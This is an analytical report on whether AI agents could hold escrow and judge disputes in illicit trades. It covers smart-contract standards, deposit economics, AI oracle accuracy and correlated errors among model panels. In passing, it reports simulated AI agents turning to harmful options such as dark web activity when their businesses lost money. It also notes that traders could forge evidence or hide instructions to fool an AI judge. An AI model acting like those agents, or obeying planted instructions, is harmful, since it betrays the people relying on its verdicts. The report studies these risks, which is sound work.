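In a 2016 paper, Juels expected criminal smart contracts to be feasible "in the near future". A limited search of public sources up to December 2026 found no documented case of a smart contract paying for a leak, a stolen key or a physical crime of the kind the paper described. It also found no AI running escrow for illegal deals. The search didn't specifically cover Telegram escrow bots, which are among the likelier places to find a case. But Allen and colleagues, whose editors include Juels, were still calling AI-powered criminal contracts a future risk in August 2026, and they cite no real case either.

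There are some near relatives:

- Darkleaks, a system built on Bitcoin, was designed for selling leaks, though it could only release them to everyone at once.
- Forsage, the subject of *Forsage* (2021), was a pyramid scheme that ran as a smart contract. Montana's securities regulator ordered it to cease and desist in 2021. The contract itself did the defrauding. It never had to find out whether anything had happened in the outside world.
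- Prediction markets let people bet on events that some of them could bring about. McConnell and Salinas, in *Modeling criminal prediction schemes on smart contracts*, examined data from real markets and found that they can give criminals a financial incentive. Nobody in such a market has agreed to commit a crime, though, so there is no deal for a third party to guarantee.

The closest evidence on AI agents comes from simulations. In *Claude Coke*, Hollbeck, Peters, von Recum and colleagues (2026) gave agents businesses to run and studied what they did when the businesses lost money. Some turned to harmful options, including dark web activity. These agents were traders with something to gain, whereas an escrow agent would hold money for two other parties.

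Criminals are using AI for other things. TRM Labs' *Artificial intelligence* scores its adoption across cryptocurrency crime at 54 out of 100 in 2026, up from about 28 in 2024. Scammers are well ahead, while drug sellers and darknet markets are still at the earliest stage. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) found that criminals mostly use AI to speed up routine work and have been slower than expected to adopt fully autonomous hacking systems. Both companies sell security products and benefit from making the threat sound large, so their reports of slow adoption are fairly believable. The University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals* goes further and reports that, as far as its researchers can tell, cybercriminals are getting no real benefit from AI in their work.

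Drug buyers' reaction to AI is also discouraging for AI escrow. Open Measures' *Increased AI Usage in Dark Web Markets*, published on December 4, 2026, tracked posts on Dread, a dark web forum similar to Reddit. Sellers had begun automating their operations with AI, which made some potential buyers reconsider their purchases. Buyers might feel differently about an AI that protects their money, but a general suspicion of AI wouldn't help it win their trust.

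### Why the forecast hasn't visibly come true

The lack of a judge is a good explanation for why criminals haven't used smart contracts for physical crimes, because the oracles those contracts needed didn't exist. But according to the paper, a contract for selling leaks needed no AI and could have run on Ethereum from the start. If criminals have ignored such contracts for ten years, something other than the lack of a judge must have put them off.

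Competition from human guarantors probably explains more. Someone selling stolen data needs buyers and a safe way to get paid. A forum or guarantee marketplace provides both, along with an administrator to complain to. A smart contract provides only the payment, and its author has to write it without mistakes. The contract could also be a trap. McConnell and Salinas analyse how fraudsters could use criminal contracts to rob participants, and a drug dealer who can't read code has no easy way to tell an honest contract from a crooked one.

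This explanation is weaker for murder and arson, because guarantors may not want that business. But there may be few people willing to pay for those crimes anyway.

Traceable funds could also be a deterrent. Anyone can inspect a contract on a public blockchain, including the police and, as Motaqy and colleagues point out, the intended target. Investigators can try to follow the reward after it is paid. But customers of Huione and Xinbi moved billions of dollars in stablecoins that investigators could also follow, so traceability doesn't deter everyone. It probably matters most for crimes serious enough that the police will spend months on a single payment.

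The remaining possibility is that people have used these contracts without anyone noticing. How likely this is depends on how visible each case would be. If there had been ten public bounties for physical crimes, each with an independent 30% chance of coming to light, the chance that all of them stayed hidden would be 0.7<sup>10</sup>, or about 3%. If there had been 100 private escrow deals, each with an independent 1% chance of discovery, the chance that all of them stayed hidden would be 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%.

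The percentages are made up, but there is good reason to expect such a difference. A bounty has to reach strangers, so people other than criminals will probably see it. Two traders who already know how to contact each other don't need to advertise, and their payment may look like any other. The absence of known cases is therefore decent evidence that public bounties are rare, but weak evidence that small private deals are.

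The last ten years are also a poor guide to what criminals will do with AI, because for most of that time smart contracts had no inexpensive way to get text read competently. According to Grossman's review, Juels said that the contracts in his novel were not feasible with the technology of the time and might never be. Language models have since become much better at this reading, but they don't bring in customers or make the money harder to trace.

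## Holding the money and enforcing the terms

An escrow agent has to read the evidence, keep the money safe and pay it out according to the verdict. Premise 2 is that an AI agent can do the last two. The safety of the traders' money depends on who or what can sign a payment.

### Four ways to hold the money

| Arrangement | Who could take the money | Whom a court could order to stop a payment | If the agent goes offline |
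|---|---|---|---|
| The operator holds the keys | The operator, or anyone who copies the keys | The operator | The operator can pay by hand, if still free and willing |
| A company's custodial wallet holds the keys | The company's staff, and usually the operator | The company or the operator | The money waits until someone with access to the account gives an instruction |
| A smart contract holds the funds and the agent gives the verdict | One trader, with help from the agent's operator, or an administrator who can change the code | The agent's operator or the administrator | A deadline can trigger a refund, but without one the money stays locked |
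| The agent's keys sit inside a TEE | Anyone who breaks the TEE or manipulates the agent | The owner of the machine, who can switch it off but not redirect the money | The money is stuck unless the keys have a backup |

If the money is in a stablecoin, its issuer can often freeze it under any of these arrangements.

The first arrangement offers little that a human guarantor doesn't. An operator who has the key can ignore the AI's verdict or invent one, so the traders would face the same risk of an exit scam.

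Custodial wallets can be safer. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026), a survey, describes Turnkey, a company that keeps keys inside TEEs and signs payments at an agent's request. The agent never handles the key, so nobody can trick it into giving the key away, and the company can refuse to sign a payment that breaks agreed rules. This suits a lawful business, but criminals would be relying on a company that is subject to the law, and they could hardly ask it for help if the agent went offline.

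If a smart contract holds the money, the agent can only choose which of the two traders receives it, so it can't pay its operator directly. The operator would need a trader's cooperation to steal the money. That may not be hard to get, because the operator could secretly be one of the sellers.

*Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (2025) proposes running an agent's keys and decision-making inside a TEE. A smart contract could then require an attestation before it accepts the agent's instructions, which combines the third and fourth arrangements. If the TEE works and nobody talks the agent into a bad payment, no human can take the money. But the machine's owner can still shut it down. If the agent holds the only key, a court-ordered shutdown would stop the payment without returning the money to anyone.

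Under existing US law, an agent's wallet can't bear legal responsibility, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026), so a court has to direct its order to a person or a company rather than the agent. When the escrow uses smart contracts and trusted execution environments (TEEs), fewer people are able to carry out such an order.

### One $100 job under ERC-8183

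The clearest lawful example of the third arrangement is ERC-8183, a draft standard that Crapis and colleagues published in February 2026. It assigns the roles of client, provider and evaluator, and moves each job through four states: Open, Funded, Submitted and Terminal. A job is Terminal once it has been completed or rejected, or has expired.

Suppose a client wants a manual translated for $100 and names an AI agent as evaluator. The client creates the job with a description and a deadline, which makes it Open, and can still cancel. Once the two sides have agreed on the price, the client pays $100 into the contract and the job becomes Funded. The client can no longer withdraw the money alone, which protects the translator from working for nothing. The translator then submits a reference to the finished work, such as a digital fingerprint of the file, and the job becomes Submitted. There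 are three ways it can end:

- **Completed.** The evaluator approves the translation and the contract pays the translator. If the platform charges 2% and the evaluator 3%, the translator gets $95.
- **Rejected.** The evaluator turns the translation down and the client gets the full $100 back.
- **Expired.** The deadline passes without a verdict. Anyone can then trigger a refund of $100 to the client, even if the translation was excellent.

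It matters who gets the money when nobody acts. On Agora, the darknet market, the seller got the money if the buyer did nothing for several weeks. Under ERC-8183, the client gets it back if the evaluator does nothing by the deadline, so a seller of illegal goods would lose both the goods and the payment if the agent acting as evaluator broke down before approving the delivery. *SoK* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a study of the systems that agents use to trade, found that the evaluator can still approve the work after the deadline if nobody has claimed the refund.

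The draft's sample code has two other features that should worry a trader. First, it pays the evaluator's fee only when the evaluator approves the work. The AI has no use for $3, but its operator, who chooses the model and writes its instructions, would gain from each approval. Second, an administrator can replace the contract's code, presumably with code that could send the money anywhere. Someone who set up their own version could change both features, but the traders would have to check that the changes had been made.

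Sun and colleagues ran the unchanged escrow contract on a private copy of Ethereum's software, using simple jobs whose results a computer could check. They deliberately included evaluators that failed in various ways. When the verdict was entirely up to whoever controlled the evaluator's address, the contract paid for all 12 bad submissions and only 8 of the 16 good ones. Adding an objective check stopped all payments for bad submissions, but the contract still paid for only 8 good ones because providers had to wait for the evaluator to run the check. When providers could run the check themselves, the contract paid for all 16 good submissions.

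These results show that the contract carries out whatever verdict it receives, but not how often real evaluators fail, since the researchers chose the failures. The software also enforced verdicts reliably in a larger test with AI judges, where all 3,840 settlements followed the decision the contract had been given, or refunded the client if there was none. But the fix that worked best isn't available for most illicit trade, because no program can check whether a parcel contains the right drugs.

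### Tests, adoption and criticism

ERC-8183 was still a draft in late November 2026. In the online discussion of Crapis and colleagues' proposal, one team reported in May that its version was running on a test network, where the money has no value, and was awaiting an outside audit. EtherWorld's *World Chain Adopts ERC-8183 as Commerce Layer for AI Agents* reports that at least two blockchains, World Chain and BNB Chain, have adopted the standard.

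The system it grew out of has seen more use. Virtuals Protocol, a company that helped write the draft, opened its own Agent Commerce Protocol to the public in July 2025. According to Own Your Mind, Virtuals reported 1.77 million completed jobs by February 2026, worth $479 million, or about $271 a job. These are the company's own figures, and the total, which it calls "Agentic GDP", may include more than escrowed payments.

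The most serious criticism is that a wrong verdict can't be corrected. Crapis and colleagues' draft proposal provides "no dispute resolution or arbitration". In the discussion of the proposal, one developer objected that a rejected provider can't fix a small mistake and resubmit, and that the client can't keep the money in escrow for a second provider to try. The client has to take the refund and start a new job. The developer works on a rival escrow system that allows retries, but the objection is fair. Another participant, who had run a similar service since December 2025, wrote that the main difficulty was the evaluator.

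Others complained, correctly, that nothing in the standard is specific to AI agents. A human guarantor could use the same contract, and would be less of a theft risk after giving up control of the money. An AI could then improve only the judging.

### What software can enforce

One advantage of software over a human enforcer is that it has no financial reason to spare a vendor. A guarantee marketplace may hesitate to confiscate the deposit of a vendor who brings in a lot of business, and other vendors will notice. *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols* (2026) argues that a smart contract removes any doubt about whether the punishment will happen, because the code confiscates the deposit as soon as someone fails a check.

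An escrow agent can take only what it already controls, so it can't take anything from someone who has deposited nothing. Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari (2018), in *Solving the Buyer and Seller's Dilemma*, write that a smart contract can police only what passes through it, and can influence everything else only by offering or withholding money. An agent can release a payment, refund it, split it if the contract allows, or forfeit a deposit. It can't get a parcel of drugs back from a buyer who won a refund by lying, make a hacker redo a bad job, or stop a seller of stolen data from selling another copy after the payment has gone through.

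Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari compare deposits from both parties to the hostages that tribes exchanged in Caesar's account of the Gallic Wars. Mafias and gangs can manage without either, because they can threaten people who have deposited nothing. An AI agent could do this only by hiring violent people, and would then be running a protection racket rather than an escrow service.

The other available punishment is a bad reputation. ERC-8004, a companion standard, includes a public registry of feedback about agents. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains that each identity is a token its owner can transfer, so a cheat could perhaps buy one with a good record. So far, these records are much weaker evidence of past behaviour than a darknet seller's rating on Agora was. Among the first 10,000 identities on Ethereum, Sun and colleagues found feedback on only 628. One source had written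 645 of the 980 entries, and none of the 219 feedback documents they could read identified a particular job.

### How large a deposit has to be

A deposit deters cheating if the expected loss is larger than the gain. Suppose a programmer is due $600 for a job, and could save $500 worth of work by delivering something that looks finished but doesn't do what the client asked for. If the evaluator catches this with probability *d*, and the programmer has put down a deposit *D*, honesty pays better when:

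*d* × (600 + *D*) > 500

The $600 payment counts toward the penalty because a programmer who gets caught loses it along with the deposit. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposal for governing economies of AI agents, puts the chance of catching this kind of subtle cheating at 70% to 90% for a human reviewer and 33% to 67% for a system that uses an AI judge. These look like rough estimates made for the design, so they are useful mainly for illustration. At a 90% chance of detection, the programmer needs no deposit. At 67% the deposit has to be about $146, and at 33% about $915, which is more than the job pays.

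If the programmer can cheat after receiving the payment, for example by selling the same code to a competitor for $500, only the deposit still deters cheating. With a one-in-three chance of detection, the deposit would have to exceed $1,500, and the agent would have to hold it for as long as the programmer could profit from cheating.

So far we have assumed that the honest programmer always gets paid. If the evaluator can err in either direction, a deposit can also be too large, because honest people will be afraid of losing it. Schwartzbach (2020), in *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce*, works out the limits on deposit size for a contract that requires deposits only in a dispute. A buyer who says the goods never came puts down a wager. The seller can give up, or match the wager and let an arbiter decide. The winner gets back their wager and the price of the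 goods, and the loser gets nothing.

For a $100 sale with an arbiter who is wrong with probability *e*, a dishonest seller who fights the dispute gains $100 with probability *e* and otherwise loses the wager. An honest seller gains $100 with probability 1 − *e*. The wager *w* has to discourage the first seller but not the second:

100*e* / (1 − *e*) < *w* < 100(1 − *e*) / *e*

| Arbiter's error rate | Smallest wager that deters a cheat | Largest wager an honest seller would risk |
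|---|---|---|
| 10% | $11 | $900 |
| 25% | $33 | $300 |
| 40% | $67 | $150 |
| 45% | $82 | $122 |
| 50% | none works | none works |

A wager equal to the price always falls inside the range, provided the arbiter is right more than half the time. This is encouraging for AI escrow because the arbiter doesn't have to be especially accurate. However, the result assumes that both traders care only about their average winnings and can find another $100 when a dispute begins.

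Stronger protection against cheating requires larger deposits. *Payment Schemes from Limited Information with Applications in Distributed Computing* (Schwartzbach, 2021) calculates the deposits needed to make cheating at least $100 worse than honesty for either side. The example is again a $100 sale of an item worth $50 to the seller, but this time the buyer decides whether to pay after delivery. If the judge is wrong 10% of the time, the buyer has to deposit $225 and the seller about $56. At a 40% error rate, the same formulas give $600 and $150.

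Deposits can be small if the contract can check delivery itself. In Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari's scheme for digital goods, the buyer knows the file's fingerprint in advance, and the contract can compare it with what the seller sent. Any deposit above zero is then enough in theory. *FileBounty* (2020) reaches a similar result for file sales, with deposits equal to the price on both sides. But a fingerprint only confirms that the file is the one promised, not that the stolen card numbers in it work. In Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari's version, if the buyer never responds, both deposits and the payment stay locked forever.

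The evaluator may need to post a bond too. A new evaluator with no reputation has little to lose by taking a bribe, however much money is in escrow. Sun and colleagues show that a bond deters bribery if it is larger than *g* / (*tq*), where *g* is what the briber gains, *t* is the number of evaluators who have to approve, and *q* is the chance that each one loses its bond for a false approval. If the briber gains $100 and a single evaluator has a 20% chance of losing its bond, the bond has to exceed $500. If three evaluators have to approve, each needs a bond of about $167. But when the quality of the work is a matter of opinion, there may be no way to prove that a verdict was dishonest, and then no bond is large enough to deter bribery.

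Deposits are poorly suited to small deals between strangers, where AI escrow looked most useful, because those traders are the least likely to have spare money to lock up. Deposits also make the holder more dangerous. If both sides deposit the price of the goods on top of the buyer's payment, the agent holds $300 for every $100 sale, and an operator with the keys would have three times as much to steal for the same fee.

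### Unclear terms and appeals

People often disagree about what they agreed to. A buyer on exploit.in might pay for malware that antivirus programs don't detect, and then find that one of them detects it three days later. If the deal didn't specify how long the malware had to stay undetected, perfect evidence about what happened wouldn't settle the dispute. A court would fill the gap using the law or the customs of the trade. An AI agent could try to do the same using the customs of the forum, but the losing side might reasonably feel that the agent had made up a term.

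*ADRP* (Stone, 2026), a draft procedure for disputes between agents, separates cases that code can settle, such as whether a signature is valid, from those that depend on meaning. Stone cites data from the arbitration service Kleros suggesting that about 40% of decentralised arbitration cases depend on unclear terms. Stone's company would publish the list of approved arbitrators, so it has an interest in the problem, but the figure isn't surprising.

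Stone's draft supplies much of what ERC-8183 lacks. The parties agree in advance on who will arbitrate and, ideally, on tests the work must pass. The person who complains pays a fee and gets it back if they win. A panel, normally of five, hears appeals. If an arbitrator misses a deadline, the recommended response is to keep holding the money and give the case to someone else. The final order can release the money, refund it or split it. Splitting would help a buyer who received 900 of 1,000 promised records, whereas ERC-8183 would pay the seller everything or nothing. The draft is meant to work alongside arbitration law, which wouldn't help criminals, but most of these procedures don't depend on a court.

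Several services already provide judges for smart contracts. Kleros pays human jurors who vote with the majority, takes money from those who don't, and allows appeals. The design assumes that jurors will expect one another to vote for the truth, but Schwartzbach noted in 2020 that nobody had measured how often they do. BNB Chain's version of ERC-8183 sends disputes to UMA, where holders of a digital token vote on contested claims, according to EtherWorld. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Service Plan Would Pair Escrow Payments With Human Review* (2026) describes a proposal that would also send disputes about quality to people, starting with a limited trial on a test network.

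GenLayer uses AI judges instead. GenLayer's *The Adjudication Layer for the Agentic Economy* describes contracts that a group of AI validators interpret and rule on. Its chief executive told Unchained, a cryptocurrency podcast, that as many as 1,500 validators can judge a dispute and still reach a verdict in minutes. The podcast said the service was not yet live, and GenLayer's documentation directs developers to a test network.

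A panel of 1,500 judges is less reliable than its size suggests if its members tend to make the same mistakes. Sun and colleagues use a formula in which *n* judges whose errors have a correlation of *r* are equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, an invented figure, 1,500 judges are equivalent to about 3.3. An appeal to a larger group of similar models could therefore repeat the original error with more confidence.

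For an illicit contract, the larger problem is who sees the evidence. One administrator sees a dispute in a guarantee marketplace, while a jury involves several strangers, and the owner of any computer running an AI validator might see it too. If an agent is wrong in 10% of $100 sales, a perfect appeal system would save the traders an average of $10 a sale. But if the appeal adds a 1 in 5,000 chance of getting caught, a buyer who would pay $50,000 to avoid arrest loses the same $10.

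## Judging whether the deal was carried out

A smart contract can carry out verdicts reliably and still pay the wrong person, because it cannot check whether a verdict is correct. Premise 3 is that an AI agent can judge performance well enough for the traders to accept its mistakes, even when one of them is lying to it. Its accuracy depends heavily on what the seller promised, because some promises leave much better evidence than others.

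### Five kinds of outcome

| Outcome | Illicit example | Best available check | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital goods that can be tested | A stolen cryptographic key | A program that tests the key | Whether the seller kept a copy |
| Publicly reported events | Vandalism of a monument | News reports | Who did it |
| Private documents | Leaked business files | Proof that the files came from the company's own website | Whether they are accurate, or worth the price |
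| Physical deliveries | A parcel of cannabis | The carrier's tracking record | What was in the parcel |
| Matters of quality | Malware that should escape detection | Comparison with the agreed terms | What the terms meant |

A fixed smart contract can test a stolen cryptographic key and release the payment, so an AI judge is hardly needed. Few other illicit goods can be checked so easily. The only sure way to test a stolen card number is to use it, which is another crime and may alert the bank. AI is more useful when someone has to read a news story, look at a photograph or interpret an agreement, but the evidence in those cases is usually weaker.

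An oracle proves only where evidence came from, but Allen and colleagues add that a trustworthy source is often a good substitute for proof that the information is correct. This helps with leaked files, because a company has little reason to post false sales figures on its own internal website. It helps much less with a photograph of an opened parcel, because the buyer who sends it wants a refund. An oracle could prove that the buyer sent the photograph, but the agent still could not determine whether the buyer had taken the drugs out first.

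For public events, the agent may also need to know who was responsible. The 2016 proposal for criminal smart contracts includes a calling card for this purpose.

### How well AI settles public questions

The best evidence on AI judges comes from prediction markets. These markets take bets on questions such as whether a court will rule by a certain date, and someone must decide what happened before the winners can collect. An escrow evaluator has a similar job, though bettors, unlike the parties to a contract, usually can't fabricate the evidence.

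Recent AI agents are good at judging whether something happened when the question is clear. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write 1,499 questions about events in late 2025, on subjects such as regulation, court cases and financial markets. In January 2026, three agents running Google's Gemini 3 Pro searched the web and answered each question, and an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 settled any disagreements. A human forecaster checked 100 randomly chosen answers and found four errors. These were one wrong yes, one wrong no, and two answers to questions that the system should have cancelled because their sources had never published the data.

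Bosse and colleagues put the accuracy at about 95%, but only 100 answers were checked, so the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6% to 9.8%. The questions were also unusually clear. The system drafted 14,073 of them, then discarded duplicates and any that its checking agents didn't rate as excellent, unambiguous and almost certain to have a findable answer. An escrow agent could be equally strict about the terms of a deal before accepting any money, but criminals who want a quick deal might not accept this.

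Results are worse with weaker models and less evidence. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) tested three models on 1,189 questions from Kalshi, an American prediction market. Each model received the same search results, with up to ten sources, and couldn't look for more. The best single model was right 82.4% of the time. The best way of combining the three models was right on 93% of sports questions and 79% of politics questions, but only 58% of questions about companies, where random guessing would be right about half the time.

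An earlier test on different questions produced a higher score. Vass, Ward and Zintus-art (2025), in *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on 1,660 outcomes from Polymarket, the prediction market where UMA's token holders settle disputes. GPT-4o was right on 89.3% of them overall, with 99.7% on sports and 84.3% on politics. The test covered only markets with more than $100,000 in trading, which tend to get plenty of press coverage, so its questions may have been easier than Kota's.

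UMA has tried to automate the same work. Its first attempt was only about 60% accurate, according to UMA's *AI Is Helping Us Find the Truth. Here's How* (2025). *UMA's AI Experiment* (UMA, 2025) reports that a later bot was right about 78% of the time. It was right on 95% of questions with a plain yes or no answer and 99.3% of those about sports and asset prices. *Inside UMA's Optimistic Truth Bot* (UMA, 2025) explains that for scores and prices, the bot writes a short program that gets the answer directly from a data provider. For other questions, it has to search the web and interpret what it finds. It was right only 72% of the time when checking whether a politician had said a particular word at a rally, partly because transcripts are often poor.

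### Comparing AI with human judges

UMA compared its bot with people, whose answers went undisputed 98.2% of the time. Wrong answers can go unchallenged, so this figure doesn't measure accuracy. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) reports 1,604 disputes for 159,447 proposed answers on Polymarket, or about 1%, and that figure has the same limitation. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) describes a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's process for deciding the truth is open to manipulation. People may therefore be less accurate than these figures suggest, which would make it easier for an AI to match them.

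Disputed cases are a better comparison for escrow, since a buyer and seller who agree don't need a judge. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) tested five models on 259 Polymarket questions that users had disputed, using only information available before UMA's final decision. Three of the models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, matched UMA's decision 88% to 90% of the time, while GPT-4o matched it 78% of the time. The better models were also fairly consistent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer three times in a row on 96% of the questions, so a trader could not gain much by asking again.

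A model scores well on this test by agreeing with UMA's voters, whether or not the voters were right. One of the disputes was over whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had worn a suit in public before July 2025. He had gone to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. More evidence wouldn't have helped, because everyone could see the photographs and people still disagreed about whether the outfit was a suit. More than $200 million had been traded on the question, and the voters settled on no, which infuriated many who had bet on yes.

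In disputes over illicit goods, the buyer and seller probably often agree on what arrived but not on whether it was good enough. Prediction markets have people who can explain the terms before anyone has to rule on them. Nechepurenko found 1,549 clarifications that the creators of Polymarket questions had added to their rules. An escrow agent could also ask the buyer and seller to clarify their terms, but once a dispute has started, each has a reason to give the answer that would win them the money.

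An agent could avoid some disputes by turning down deals that are likely to cause them. Wen and colleagues tested whether models can predict disputes by showing them the rules for 549 markets that users later disputed and 549 that they didn't. The best model told the two groups apart 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers think most disputes arise because events unfold in messy ways that nobody can foresee by reading the rules. Even a carefully worded agreement to deliver a parcel can't cover everything that might happen to it in the post.

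### Why illicit deals are harder to judge

An agent settling a bet on a court ruling or football score can check many reports, most of them from people with no stake in the bet. A drug sale may leave no public record except a parcel's tracking history, which both traders have tried to keep to a minimum, so the agent has to rely on whatever they choose to send.

Models can treat missing evidence as proof that something didn't happen. One question Kota used was whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode of *Saturday Night Live* in a particular season. He did, but none of the ten sources in the search results mentioned him, so all three models answered no. On another question, the search returned only old forecasts of a share index, and the models concluded that the index had never reached the required level. An escrow agent could similarly refuse to pay for a job because it found no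 report of it. Buyers of illegal services are often paying partly for secrecy, so such an agent would tend to withhold payment from the most careful sellers.

The opposite mistake is to trust evidence too easily. Bosse and colleagues found that their Gemini agents tended to accept snippets from search results without checking whether the question allowed that source. This did little harm when nobody was trying to fool them, but a seller with $100 at stake might find it worthwhile to put up a false web page.

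The investment firm a16z crypto argues that an AI judge would be hard to manipulate if the market fixed the model and its instructions in advance. To change the result, someone would have to corrupt the sources the model reads or, much earlier, the data used to train it. The firm invests in this industry, but its argument is reasonable for an election covered by hundreds of journalists. In a private drug deal, the sources are the buyer and the seller, and either can easily lie. They could also hide instructions to the model in their evidence, which is a separate problem from forgery.

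Generative AI has made it much easier to forge images and documents, which used to take some skill, and vendors on the guarantee marketplaces already sell tools for making deepfakes. The technology that makes an AI judge possible also makes its job harder. An agent could look for signs of editing, or ask for a new photograph with a particular object in it, but a good image generator may be able to produce that photograph too. The agent could catch reused fakes by comparing new evidence with old cases, but it would have to keep an archive of its clients' crimes, which they would strongly oppose.

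Other people can sometimes expose a forgery. *Evidence Markets* (2026) proposes a system in which a language model decides whether to admit each piece of evidence, rejecting anything irrelevant, incorrect or duplicated. Anyone in the market can then challenge the decision by putting up money. This could work for public questions, which strangers can investigate themselves. It wouldn't help two drug traders, because strangers couldn't find out what was in their parcel.

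The most convincing proof is often the most incriminating. A video of an arson attack might satisfy the agent, but it could also convict the person who filmed it, and a photograph of drugs may show a hand or a room that the police can identify. A forger risks less, since a fake video of a fire that never happened is poor evidence of arson. The agent may therefore reject vague evidence from an honest seller but accept a detailed fake.

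### How accurate the agent has to be

An agent doesn't need to be right every time. It needs to be right often enough that the seller does better by doing the job than by pretending to have done it. Suppose the seller is due a price *P* for a job that costs *C* to do. The agent pays a seller who hasn't done the job with probability *a* (the false acceptance rate) and refuses one who has with probability *b* (the false rejection rate). Forging the evidence costs *k*. A seller who does the job can expect to make (1 − *b*)*P* − *C*, and one who cheats can expect *aP* − *k*. The seller has a financial reason to do the job only if:

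(1 − *b*)*P* − *C* ≥ *aP* − *k*

Suppose the price is $100, the job costs the seller $60, the agent wrongly rejects 10% of completed jobs, and forging evidence costs nothing. Doing the job then earns the seller $30 on average. If the agent accepts 10% of forgeries, cheating earns $10 on average, so the seller does the job. If it accepts 35%, cheating earns $35 and the seller cheats, even though the agent rejects most forgeries.

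Rearranging the condition gives a limit on the two error rates added together:

*a* + *b* ≤ 1 − (*C* − *k*) / *P*

In the example, the agent's two error rates can add up to at most 40%. Both kinds of error affect the seller's choice between doing the job and forging equally, because refusing to pay honest sellers weakens their reason to be honest as much as paying cheats does. The limit depends heavily on the seller's profit. The table shows the highest cost at which a seller would still do a $100 job if forging is free and the agent makes both kinds of error equally often.

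| Agent's accuracy | Highest cost at which the seller does the job |
|---|---|
| 95% | $90 |
| 83% | $66 |
| 70% | $40 |
| 58% | $16 |
| 50% | $0 |

An agent that was 95% accurate would therefore be good enough for most trades, and 83% would be enough for goods with a good profit margin. Kota's panel scored 58% on questions about companies. An agent with that accuracy would be useful only to sellers whose goods cost them almost nothing, such as copies of stolen data.

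The accuracy figures from prediction markets can't be carried straight into this table, because those studies mostly measured honest mistakes. *a* is the chance of fooling the agent on purpose, and a cheat will choose whatever the agent is worst at detecting. A cheat may also be able to try repeatedly. If each forgery independently has a 5% chance of success, a seller who submits ten has about a 40% chance that at least one gets through. The agent could accept only one submission per deal, but then an honest seller who sent a blurred photograph would lose, which raises *b*.

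Making forgery more expensive helps, though perhaps not for long. With a false acceptance rate of 35%, the seller in the example goes back to doing the job once a forgery costs more than $5. But a seller who spends $20 on one good fake and uses it for 100 sales pays 20 cents per sale.

A deposit can make up for a mediocre judge. If the seller loses a deposit *D* whenever the agent rules against them, the condition becomes:

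(1 − *a* − *b*)(*P* + *D*) ≥ *C* − *k*

In the case where the seller cheated, a deposit of just over $9 would be enough to make honesty the more profitable choice again. But as with Schwartzbach's wagers, no deposit works if the agent's verdicts are no better than guesses. In a dispute over an untracked parcel, where the agent has only one person's word against the other's and no history for either, its verdict would be close to a guess.

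Sellers may also cheat because sending real evidence is dangerous. In the first example, doing the job earned the seller $20 more than cheating. If honest evidence could lead the police to the seller and forged evidence couldn't, an extra 1 in 2,500 chance of arrest would wipe out that advantage for someone who would pay $50,000 to avoid being arrested. An agent accurate enough to deter cheating in a laboratory could therefore still leave real criminals better off cheating.

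Buyers can also cheat by claiming that the parcel was empty after they have received the drugs. Each time this works, it counts as a false rejection. On Agora, the buyer's rating of the seller had some effect on later sales, but an agent that handles a single deal between strangers may never handle another deal for either of them.

### Whether a panel of models would help

Taking a majority vote among several models works very well when their mistakes are independent. Suppose each of three models wrongly pays 20% of cheats and wrongly refuses 10% of honest sellers. A majority vote would cut those rates to about 10% and 3%. If a $100 job costs the seller $80, honesty earns the seller more than cheating only when the two error rates add up to less than 20%. They add up to 30% for a single model and about 13% for the panel, so the seller would profit more from cheating only with the single model.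 But if all three models always made the same mistakes, the panel would be no better than one of them.

AI models from different companies can make many of the same mistakes, so a panel of them may judge little better than one model. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested how well models choose the better of two AI-written answers. On the main test, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91% to 93% of the time, and their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. At that correlation, even 1,500 judges would be equivalent to only about 1.8.

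Better models don't seem to solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. Hossain and colleagues got more independent opinions by adding five weaker models to a group of six strong ones, but the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than the three strong models from different companies.

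Other tests have produced similar results. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models how pairs of sentences were logically related and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The nine models were equivalent to about two independent votes, and the best single model matched or beat the panel. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a vote among 15 models scored 84.3% on legal questions, while the best model alone scored 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

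In Kota's test, a vote weighted by each model's confidence was right 83.4% of the time, one percentage point more than the best single model. Three models that accurate should have reached about 91% if their errors were independent. Letting the models debate reduced accuracy to 76%. Kota blames confident models that argued others out of correct answers. But models changed their answers in only 88 cases, and nearly half of those changes were improvements, so this probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

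None of these tests used forged evidence, where the models' shared weaknesses could matter more. A fake photograph that fools one model may well fool the others, and a seller who knows which models are on the panel can prepare for all of them.

A panel is more useful for identifying difficult cases. In Kota's test, the three models agreed with high confidence on 47% of the questions and were right on 97.9% of those. When they split two to one, the majority was right only 58% of the time. A lawful service could pay out automatically when the models agree with high confidence and send the rest to a person, much as UMA wants AI to propose answers and humans to decide.

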